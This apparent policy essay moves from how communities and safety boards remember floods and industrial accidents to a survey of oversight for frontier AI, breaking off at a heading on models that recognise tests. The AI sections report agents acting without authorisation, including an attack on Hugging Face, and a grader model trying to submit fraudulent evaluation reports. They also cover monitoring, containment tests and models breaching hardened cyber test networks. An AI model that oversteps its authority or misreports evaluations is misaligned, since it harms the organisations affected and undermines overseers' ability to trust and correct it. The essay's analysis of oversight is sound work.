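American homeowners returned to their old insurance habits within nine years of a flood, and insurers' prices also gradually come back down after a large loss. Investigation boards and memorials are meant to keep a disaster in mind for longer. They have less to add if communities remember for a long time without them.

### Seven floods on the Vltava

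Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, used where people chose to settle as evidence of how long they remembered floods. The Vltava, which runs through Prague, had seven extreme floods between 1118 and 1845. The researchers took 1,293 Czech towns and villages founded in the 25 years before one of these floods or the 50 years after it, and measured how high each stood above the nearest watercourse. They counted 25 years as a generation.

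People founded settlements on higher ground in the first generation after a flood, but the second generation built about as low as people had before it. A larger sample showed no clear change in the next two generations. Fanta and colleagues conclude that a flood stops influencing where people settle once the witnesses have died, and that communities need a reminder about once a generation.

The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. The rest of the Czech lands, used as a comparison area, showed the same rise and fall, and the rise there was larger. The researchers say this is because many of the floods hit those areas too. That is likely, but it leaves the study without an unaffected region, so something other than floods may have moved settlers uphill and back. In valleys with mapped flood zones, the share of new settlements inside the zone did not differ significantly before and after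 floods. Settlers who returned to the river may also have remembered the danger but gone back because they needed water every day and expected a great flood only once in several generations.

*The Economist* compared the finding with New Orleans, where Hurricane Katrina struck 40 years after Hurricane Betsy, according to the Czech University of Life Sciences Prague. Louisiana's governor had vowed in 1965 that nothing like Betsy would happen again. The comparison only partly fits, because the federal government began building a levee system after Betsy. The system was still unfinished when Katrina arrived, and some of its walls had design faults.

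Memory can last much longer when acting on it takes little effort. A tsunami devastated the Indonesian island of Simeulue in 1907, and islanders passed the story down in songs and lullabies, with an instruction to run to the hills if the ground shakes hard and the sea draws back. In December 2004, the first waves reached the island within about ten minutes of the earthquake. Seven of its roughly 78,000 people died, while the same tsunami killed well over 100,000 on the Sumatran mainland. Hills close to the villages helped, but people still had to know to climb them. Following the instruction took the islanders no effort for 97 years, whereas a Czech farmer who stayed away from the river had to carry water uphill every day.

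### The same accident a decade later

Employees leave a company much sooner than witnesses to a disaster die. The Chemical Engineer's *From Black Books to Learning* quotes Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer who advised the company ICI on safety: "Organisations have no memory; only people have memories and they move on". In *Lessons from Disaster*, Kletz collected cases of similar accidents recurring within the same company, typically after a decade or so.

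In 1928 gas leaked past a closed valve into a pipe that men were altering, and the explosion killed one of them. The investigation recommended blocking such pipes with a metal plate instead of relying on a valve. In 1967, 39 years later, a fitter at the same company opened a pump with only valves to hold back the hot oil. One valve was open, so oil escaped and caught fire, and three men died. Kletz advised companies to include in each safety rule the reason for it and the accident that led to it, so that a manager who wants to save time knows what the rule is for.

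An engineer writing in The Chemical Engineer reviewed 60 years of incidents at one site and found that quite similar events recurred every 10 to 15 years, which loosely matched the turnover of production staff. This is plausible, because if 7 per cent of a plant's staff leave each year, about half of those present at an accident will have left after ten years, and nearly nine in ten after thirty.

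These cases do not show how often companies forget. A large site has many incidents in 60 years, and some will resemble each other by chance. Writers on safety are also more likely to notice accidents that recur than those that don't. The AIChE bulletin *Are We Reliving Past Incidents?* (2014), for example, describes a Norwegian plant where a fume filter ignited vapour in a tank, much as another filter had before. OHS Insider's *Why do big companies continue to make the same safety mistakes* describes broader research, which similarly found that firms concentrated on safety after a serious error, then gradually gave more weight to other goals such as efficiency.

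### How an investigation board stores memory

A permanent investigation board keeps the record of an accident outside the company that had it. The United States has one for transport, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and another for chemical accidents, the Chemical Safety Board (CSB).

Both boards are separate from the regulators, because an investigator may have to conclude that the regulator was at fault. The NTSB was tied to the transport department when it began in 1967, and Congress made it fully independent in 1975. Neither board can fine anyone, and federal law keeps their conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which gives witnesses less reason to stay silent. Witnesses are only partly protected, since police and regulators can run their own inquiries into the same accident.

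The boards also follow up on their recommendations. According to CSB's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates*, staff monitor every recommendation and assess the replies, and the board members vote on each recommendation's status. The published reports are open to anyone and more detailed than near-miss databases, and investigators can compare accidents at unconnected companies. Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026) reports that the CSB linked three 2019 disasters, at a Texas tank terminal, a Philadelphia refinery and a Texas chemical plant. The accidents started differently, but none of the sites had adequate equipment to shut off the flow of chemicals from a safe distance.

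| | NTSB | CSB |
|---|---|---|
| Started work | 1967 | 1998 |
| Can compel evidence | Yes | Yes |
| Can fine or order changes | No | No |
| Who must reply by law | The transport secretary, within 90 days | The heads of the environment and labour departments, within 180 days |
| Recommendations | More than 15,000 | 1,061 |
| Result | About 80 per cent accepted | 88 per cent closed |
| Annual budget | About $140 million (2024) | $14 million (2026) |

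The CSB's count of closed recommendations in the table is not comparable with the NTSB's acceptance rate, because the CSB can also close a recommendation that the recipient has refused or that no longer applies. It counts 932 as closed and 129 as open. The NTSB's acceptance rate is far above the 23 per cent for Britain's Climate Change Committee, perhaps because a faulty part is easier to replace than a heating system. Some recipients may also have planned the recommended changes anyway.

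Companies have no legal duty to answer either board. In April 2021, an explosion at a resin plant in Columbus, Ohio, killed one worker and injured eight. According to Salley (2026), in *Safety board*, the company has not carried out or properly answered any of the CSB's five recommendations. *CSB Says Company Has Not Acted on Recommendations* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) reports that the company also ignored a letter the board sent after the company's guilty plea to a federal crime over the explosion.

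However, a board can keep repeating its advice for longer than any official stays in a job. In 1969 two trains collided head-on near Darien, Connecticut, killing four people, and the NTSB called for a system that would stop a train automatically if its driver missed a signal. In September 2008 a driver who had been sending text messages passed a red signal in Los Angeles, and 25 people died. Congress required the system a month later. By the time railways finished installing it in 2020, the NTSB had investigated about 150 accidents that the system could have prevented. It took another disaster to get the law passed, but because of the NTSB's four decades of reminders, legislators had a remedy ready while the public was still paying attention.

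### The attempts to close the Chemical Safety Board

The CSB exists by statute, so the president cannot abolish it alone (Chemical Facility Security News, *CSB and the 119th Congress*, 2025). He can ask Congress to stop funding it, and President Trump has done so six times since 2017 (Sherwood, *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*, 2026).

AIHA's *Budget Proposal Would Eliminate CSB, Begin Closure This Fiscal Year* (2025) reports that, under the 2025 request, the agency expected to start closing within months, before the next fiscal year began. Congress rejected the request and gave the board $14 million in a package that passed 397 to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. CSB's next request, *Budget Request FY 2027*, again proposes $0.

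The White House told Sherwood that the CSB is an unconstitutional independent agency and that it duplicates the work of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss the board's members at will, which would answer the first objection without closing the board. The second objection is partly right, because both regulators also investigate serious accidents. But they mainly look for breaches of their own rules, while the CSB can find that the rules are too weak. In 2024 it asked both to strengthen their requirements for remote shut-off equipment, and more than two years later both recommendations were still open.

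### Longview

On 26 May 2026 a storage tank failed at the Nippon Dynawave paper mill in Longview, Washington. It released about 900,000 gallons of white liquor, a scalding, caustic liquid that breaks down wood, into a courtyard and buildings where employees were gathering for morning meetings. Eleven workers died. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) opened its investigation the next day.

The CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Update on Investigation* (2026) sets out what investigators knew by August. In July 2025 an inspection contractor found that much of the tank's steel shell was thinner than the calculated safe minimum. The contractor called the tank "not fit for continued service" unless the company repaired it, and recommended an internal inspection. External inspections in October and February found the same thinning. The company did not inspect the inside, repair the shell,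 take the tank out of service or reduce the load on it. The CSB has not yet determined the cause of the failure. ABC13 Houston's *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026) reports that the company declined to comment on individual findings. OPB's *Longview chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026) reports that the company's president told employees he was "disappointed" with the update.

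Nothing connects the budget dispute to the accident. The CSB does not inspect plants, it kept its funding throughout, and the company already had a written warning.

The CSB had already investigated a similar case and published its report in 2002. In July 2001, a corroded acid tank at the Motiva refinery in Delaware exploded and collapsed, killing a worker, after inspectors had repeatedly recommended examining it from the inside. Investigators have not said whether anyone responsible for the Longview tank knew about the case. A public archive can preserve a lesson for decades, but a manager deciding whether to shut down a tank will only learn it by looking for it or by having someone on the staff who remembers it.

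The deaths did not change the House committee's plans for the board. Republicans had already proposed cutting its budget by more than 40 per cent, and eight days after the accident the committee announced that it had approved the bill by 35 votes to 27 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Interior and Environment Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would give the board $8 million (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *FY27 Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies Summary*). The Senate Appropriations Committee released its own version on 12 November. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December (Stand Up for Science Foundation, *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*), and Congress has not settled the final amount.

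The board is still working. It released a safety video on 12 November, and Occupational Health & Safety's *Nippon Dynawave Details Probe into Fatal Longview Mill Incident* (2026) reports that crews were dismantling the tank and preserving evidence later that month. But the president has left three of the board's five seats empty. Vacancies during his first term contributed to a backlog of 14 unfinished investigations by 2021, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Trump administration tries to slash funding for chemical disaster oversight*. The two remaining members began five-year terms in February 2022, so the board may soon have nobody to vote on its reports, even if Congress keeps funding it.

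### Wreckage, rings and stones

Memorials can reach people who will never read an investigation report. One example is the US Navy's recording of a collapsing submarine hull. Another is the training centre Japan Airlines built around the crash of one of its jumbo jets, which lost its tail fin and hit a mountain on 12 August 1985, killing 520 of the 524 people aboard. Boeing technicians had wrongly repaired a bulkhead at the rear of the cabin seven years earlier, and nobody had noticed.

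Japan Airlines opened its Safety Promotion Center near Tokyo's Haneda airport in April 2006, the year after a series of safety lapses led the transport ministry to order improvements. Employees visit as part of their training and see the torn bulkhead from the 1985 crash of Flight 123, along with farewell notes that passengers wrote as the aircraft went down. Someone who joined the airline at 22 in 1985 would be 63 now, so almost everyone who visits learns about the crash second-hand.

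It is hard to tell whether the centre has changed how the airline's staff work. No passenger has died in a crash of one of its planes since 1985, but the centre did not exist for the first 21 of those years. In January 2024 all 379 people aboard a Japan Airlines jet escaped after it hit another aircraft at Haneda and caught fire. Cabin crews regularly rehearse evacuations, which explains the escape better than the centre does. In December 2024 two of the airline's captains drank too much before a flight from Melbourne and then lied about it.

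Many Canadian engineers wear an iron ring on the little finger of their working hand, where it rubs against the page as they write or draw. They receive it at a ceremony that dates from 1925, with words by Rudyard Kipling. Contrary to a popular myth, the first rings were not made from the wreckage of the Quebec Bridge, which collapsed during construction in 1907 and killed 75 workers. Nobody seems to have tested whether the rings make engineers more careful, and so many Canadian engineers wear one that there is no obvious group to compare them with.

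Research on similar reminders is discouraging. In a 2008 experiment, students who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less on a paid test. When about 20 laboratories repeated the experiment a decade later, the reminder made no difference. Cheating on a short test is very different from designing a bridge, but the result is a reason not to assume that a symbol works.

Japan's tsunami stones carry more specific advice. Survivors put up hundreds of them along the north-eastern coast, and the one in the hamlet of Aneyoshi, erected after the 1933 tsunami, is inscribed with a warning not to build homes below it. Residents obeyed, and in 2011 the water stopped short of their houses. But Aneyoshi is famous because its stone worked, and many people elsewhere built below theirs. Several villages that moved uphill after the 1896 tsunami had drifted back to the shore by the time of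 the 1933 tsunami.

Since 1960 Japan has held a national disaster day on 1 September, the anniversary of the 1923 earthquake that killed about 105,000 people in and around Tokyo. Millions have taken part in its drills. Anniversary drills change behaviour, but sometimes for the worse. On 3 March 2011, the anniversary of the 1933 tsunami, residents of the Unosumai district in the city of Kamaishi practised evacuating to a nearby disaster prevention centre. The centre was easier for older people to reach than the hills, but it was not an official tsunami refuge. When a tsunami struck eight days later, many residents went there again, and more than 160 people died in the building.

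### Remembering the wrong wave

A memorial best prepares people for a repeat of the disaster it commemorates. After the 1933 tsunami, the town of Taro, farther up the same coast, built a sea wall about 10 metres high. This was roughly the height of the 1933 wave there, although the 1896 wave had reached about 15 metres. In 2011 a tsunami went over the wall, and some of the people who died had stayed at home because they trusted the wall.

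In a paper on corporate memory for the Institution of Chemical Engineers, Macleod recalls Kletz's claim that there are no new accidents. This is a useful exaggeration in an industry where pipes and valves have been failing in much the same ways for a century. But it cannot be true of the first disaster of a new kind, and even a board's excellent reports on every past accident may give no warning of one.

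For several years before the 2011 tsunami, the engineer Toshitaka Katada helped teachers in Kamaishi teach children to distrust the official hazard map, which was based on earlier tsunamis, and to keep climbing. The map showed two schools in Unosumai as safe. Their pupils ran anyway, and when they reached the planned refuge they decided it was too low and went higher. The sea flooded both schools and the refuge, but nearly all of the city's roughly 2,900 schoolchildren survived. They had learned not to rely on the last disaster to judge how big the next would be. This training is only a partial answer, because the children still knew what kind of danger was coming and which way to run. People cannot learn those things from history if that kind of disaster has never happened.

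## Which of these designs are already being tried on frontier AI?

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe from which overseers could learn, but smaller incidents keep happening, so frontier AI is not in a quiet period in the ordinary sense. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour, mostly by agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that did something nobody had authorised. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, dates the earliest to January and the latest to 6 October, with most in May or June. Some affected outside organisations, but the cases are closer to the incidents and near misses in Naval Reactors' pyramid than to the accident at its tip.

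OpenAI set up its disclosure page after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (ABC News, 2026) covers the company's promise to keep monitoring such behaviour, and *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new process for staff to report safety issues internally. The company has often learned of incidents late. The four cases it added in October all happened in June, and it did not learn of three until August or September.

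OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all its evaluations and all its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. This wider monitoring may increase the number of published cases even if the models behave better, so outsiders need a second count that does not rely on OpenAI's monitors. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, plans to look for failures that the monitors missed in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. That could provide a partial second count for one training run.

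### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with staff-like access inside an AI company, who can also examine how the company trains and monitors its models.

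In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving METR this kind of access. The fullest account of the terms is in Japanese, in 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Six METR employees received company hardware, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of its models' internal design. It compares the arrangement to how supervisors permanently station examiners inside the largest banks.

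METR can publish its analysis of risks, incidents and safeguards without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories defined beforehand, and has the final say on what falls into them. METR may then state publicly what access it had. Anthropic entered the arrangement voluntarily, and no law prevents the company from ending it.

METR's earlier reviews show some of what this access can uncover. In October, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) had been low in July. But it attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or training, and it doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. The Nimrod safety case had a similar weakness, since its writers would probably have called the aircraft safe whether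 or not it was. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's October review, but did neither.

In a longer assessment, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic for eleven weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is about 1,100 hours on one question, compared with the 1,245 hours a year that NRC staff proposed for inspecting a typical two-reactor site. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

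Outsiders can check little of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the important gaps. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from this assessment, a broader right than the one it announced in October.

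OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR will examine the reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six spending four months studying whether models try to undermine human control. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

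Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms for the fourth assessor. OpenAI must approve the assessor's staff, who have six weeks from early December to judge OpenAI's own tests of its models. They cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but they will say which of their requests for access OpenAI refused. The unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee can halt a model's release under terms agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025, so the assessor's findings could lead it to stop one.

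OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce writes that its pilot does not provide it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The short stays may be as limiting as the restricted access, since even resident nuclear inspectors take a year or two to get to know a plant.

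Both companies choose their own evaluators, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment there. But METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies they assess, which supply only computing and practical support. Funders committed about $71 million to METR in six months of 2026. Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, directly. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government money would be better.

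In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The NRC discourages its resident inspectors from having much weaker ties. METR has still publicly disagreed with Anthropic, but readers cannot know whether these ties softened its judgement. Gyges is right that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, and a company would be most tempted to do so when a report is unwelcome.

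### Duties to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a safety framework and review it every year. They must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

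Developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries are due whether or not something has gone wrong, like the letters that captains write to the director of Naval Reactors. SB 53 also requires developers to give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. The company must tell the employee each month what it is doing about the concern, which is a stronger right to an answer than METR has.

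But the law defines critical incidents narrowly. Most categories require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to evade control can also count, but only if this shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. So the law doesn't cover many near misses. OpenAI's public disclosures go further, but OpenAI can stop making them at any time.

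New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the deadline to 72 hours and gives oversight to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. State legislators can repeal either law, and Congress could override both. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

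The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets more detailed deadlines. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send a first report within 2 days of a model seriously disrupting critical infrastructure, 5 days of a serious security breach, 10 days of a death and 15 days of other serious harm. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. But the AI Act behind the code is binding, and companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, a power that neither American state law provides.

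### Audits before standards

In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, the first state law requiring yearly independent audits of large frontier AI developers. The audits begin in 2028. How much they reveal will depend partly on who selects and pays the auditors.

A federal scheme is moving faster but is voluntary. In September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose commitments include working with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Any signatory can leave without breaking a law, and a later president could drop the accord.

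It is also unclear what the auditors would check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that AI companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify or refute. Researchers also lack settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. An AI auditor can confirm that a company followed its own procedures but, unlike a Dutch dike engineer, cannot yet say with much confidence whether the protection is good enough. Cotra concludes that companies should publish more of the underlying evidence so researchers can work out what the standards should be.

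### Safety cases and containment tests

OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had started writing safety cases for its frontier models. A model now needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to use the model more widely, as periodic renewal does for a reactor operator. But unlike safety cases for offshore platforms in Britain, OpenAI's don't have to be accepted by an outside regulator, and OpenAI can change the procedure.

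Apollo's assessment, which OpenAI describes as complementing its safety cases, shows what such an argument might contain. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. The second and third claims rely on finding no subversion, so they are only as strong as the detection described in the fourth.

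Even perfect detection would leave wide uncertainty about the rate of subversion. Suppose evaluators run 10,000 independent tests and see no subversion. By the 3/n rule, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, so a model that carries out a million tasks a day could misbehave 300 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real work and that the model behaves the same way in both, which it may not do if it recognises the tests.

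METR has tried something closer to a periodic safety review. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed four companies and their safeguards, not just individual models. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, regardless of when companies release anything. The companies took part voluntarily, gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and decided which non-public information it could publish.

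OpenAI also tests the barriers around its models. In November it said that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that it continually uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in the containment. If someone orders a halt, a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds. Continual testing avoids long gaps like those between national pandemic exercises, and it lets engineers fix weaknesses before a dangerous model finds them.

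But OpenAI designs, runs and grades this test itself, as American nuclear companies will do with their security drills from 2028. The test also depends on models honestly reporting what they find. Forlini writes that in the 6 October incident, a model OpenAI used as an automated grader tried to submit fraudulent reports about an evaluation. People therefore need to check the models doing the testing too, for example by planting known weaknesses and seeing whether the models report them.

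### Government testers

In 2023, Britain gave the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute £100 million in initial funding. For 2024, the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American equivalent, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In six months of 2026, funders committed about $70 million to METR.

The British and American governments set up their institutes by administrative decision, without legislation to fix their mandates. The institutes test models by agreement with the companies and had no legal power to demand access when they started. Politicians can also redirect them easily. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from their institute's name, and the US Commerce Department told its institute to help guard against burdensome foreign regulation. The American institute's first director left after about a year. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken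 state of government evals* reported in April 2026 that Chris Fall would take over. By contrast, the head of Naval Reactors has an eight-year term set by law.

The institutes may still matter more than you would expect from their budgets. Britain's institute has recruited specialists who can test unreleased models, and governments may let only their own staff run classified tests of cyberattack or weapons risks. But a company that disliked the results could stop cooperating, unless the government obtained a legal right of access.

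### Insurers keep their distance

Insurers could charge AI companies with weak safeguards more, but many would rather not cover the risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. Insurers that exclude AI losses will have as little reason to prevent them as Victorian boiler insurers had to prevent stokers' deaths.

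Some specialist firms sell AI insurance. In 2025 Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that pay out when an AI tool performs badly. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, tests AI agents against its own standard before insuring them. These products mainly cover businesses that use AI. Insurers can learn which precautions work because these businesses will have many small losses, such as when a chatbot gives a customer wrong information.

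Frontier developers could cause much larger losses. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one source put the amount much lower. Suppose a precaution would reduce the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident by 1 in 1,000. It would save the public an average of $10 million a year, but it would save an insurer whose payout is capped at $300 million only $300,000. SB 53 does not require developers to carry insurance, and they have no equivalent of the nuclear industry's system for sharing accident costs.

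### No investigation board

No permanent body investigates AI incidents the way the NTSB investigates plane crashes. OpenAI investigates its own incidents and decides what to publish. In July 2026, METR proposed which questions outside investigators should answer and what access they might need. Transluce also investigates incidents, but neither organization can compel a company to hand over evidence. After an incident involving several companies, such as the one at Hugging Face, an independent board could compare the companies' records.

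The table compares the current arrangements by features that mattered in older industries.

| Arrangement | Legal force | Tenure or frequency | Money | Who picks the checkers | Duty to respond | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Voluntary | Ongoing, no guaranteed term | METR's funders | Anthropic | None | None |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Voluntary | Pilots, one of only six weeks | Varies; Transluce is unpaid | OpenAI | None, but Transluce can appeal to a board committee | Only through that committee |
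| California and New York reporting laws | Binding; New York's from January 2027 | After incidents, plus regular summaries in California | State agencies | No inspectors | California: to employees who raise concerns | None, only fines |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, backed by a binding Act | First reports within 2 to 15 days | EU budget for enforcement | Mostly the developer | To the Commission's formal requests | Commission can withdraw a model |
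| Illinois audits | Binding | Yearly from 2028 | Private audit fees | Law requires independence | Next audit can follow up | None for the auditor |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Auditors by 31 December 2026, standards by 31 January 2027 | Companies | Companies | No legal duty | None |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Voluntary | Before each wider use | OpenAI | OpenAI | Internal only | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's containment tests | Voluntary | Continual | OpenAI | OpenAI | Internal only | OpenAI, within 35 seconds |
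| British and American institutes | Testing by agreement | No mandate fixed by law at the start | Public budgets | Government | None | None |
| AI insurance | Voluntary | Until the policy ends | Premiums | Insurer | Only as a condition of cover | Insurer can only refuse cover |
| Permanent investigation board | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

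## Which designs would survive a technology that keeps changing?

Nearly all the arrangements that companies and governments are trying for frontier AI copy institutions whose hazards barely change. The North Sea threatens the Netherlands much as it did in 1953, and a reactor built in 1980 can still fail in ways its designers would recognise. Engineers who watch such a hazard for forty years understand it increasingly well. AI developers replace their models every few months, so some of what an overseer learns soon goes out of date. A sceptic can therefore argue that the older designs worked because experience accumulated, and that they would fail without that accumulation.

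### What a quiet year is worth when the hazard grows

The 3/n rule for clean records assumes a constant accident rate. Suppose instead that the expected number of disasters is λ in the first year and grows by a known factor g every year. Over T years the expected total is

λ(1 + g + g² + … + g^(T−1)) = λ(g^T − 1)/(g − 1).

The chance of seeing no disaster in those T years is exp(−total), so the highest total that a quiet record leaves reasonably open is again about 3. That makes λ = 3(g − 1)/(g^T − 1). Next year's expected number is λg^T, so its 95 per cent upper bound is

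3(g − 1)g^T/(g^T − 1).

As T increases, this falls towards 3(g − 1) and no further.

| Quiet years so far | Constant hazard (3/T) | Hazard grows 10% a year | Hazard doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.30 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 3.10 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 3.00 |
| 40 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 3.00 |
| Lowest possible bound | 0 | 0.30 | 3.00 |

If the hazard grows by 10 per cent a year, even a century without a disaster cannot rule out an expected 0.3 disasters next year, or about a one in four chance of at least one. If the hazard doubles every year, no disaster-free record, however long, can rule out a 95 per cent chance of a disaster next year. This is because the danger next year is slightly greater than in all the earlier years combined, so surviving those years is almost no evidence that next year will be safe.

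These bounds are the highest levels of danger consistent with the record, not estimates of the actual danger. The factor g also includes the effect of safeguards. If safeguards improve faster than models become dangerous, g is below 1 and the bound falls faster over quiet years than it would under a constant hazard. At g = 0.9, the bound after ten years is 0.16 instead of 0.30. Nobody has measured g for frontier AI, so a company that points to its clean record has to show by other means that g is low.

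### Reviews slower than the models

In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. According to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), in May a newer version solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had solved Cooling Tower before.

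AISI then built a hardened network called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network had taken five months to build, and AISI's head said he had expected it "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a mistake in the setup gave the models some help, so the result does not show what an ordinary user could do. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but a yearly audit of these abilities done each April would have been badly out of date by autumn.

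More frequent reviews would help, but nobody knows how frequent they should be. AISI measures the cyber tasks that models can complete by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Task length would grow 2.8-fold between yearly reviews at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* adds that two later models exceeded even the faster trend, and that this could be a one-time jump. A model that can complete tasks six times as long is not necessarily six times as dangerous, but a regulator who had set a review interval in November would have had reason to change it by February.

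A model's measured capability, unlike a dike's height, also depends on the tester's resources. AISI found that models appear more capable when evaluators let them use more computing power.

### Models that recognise a test

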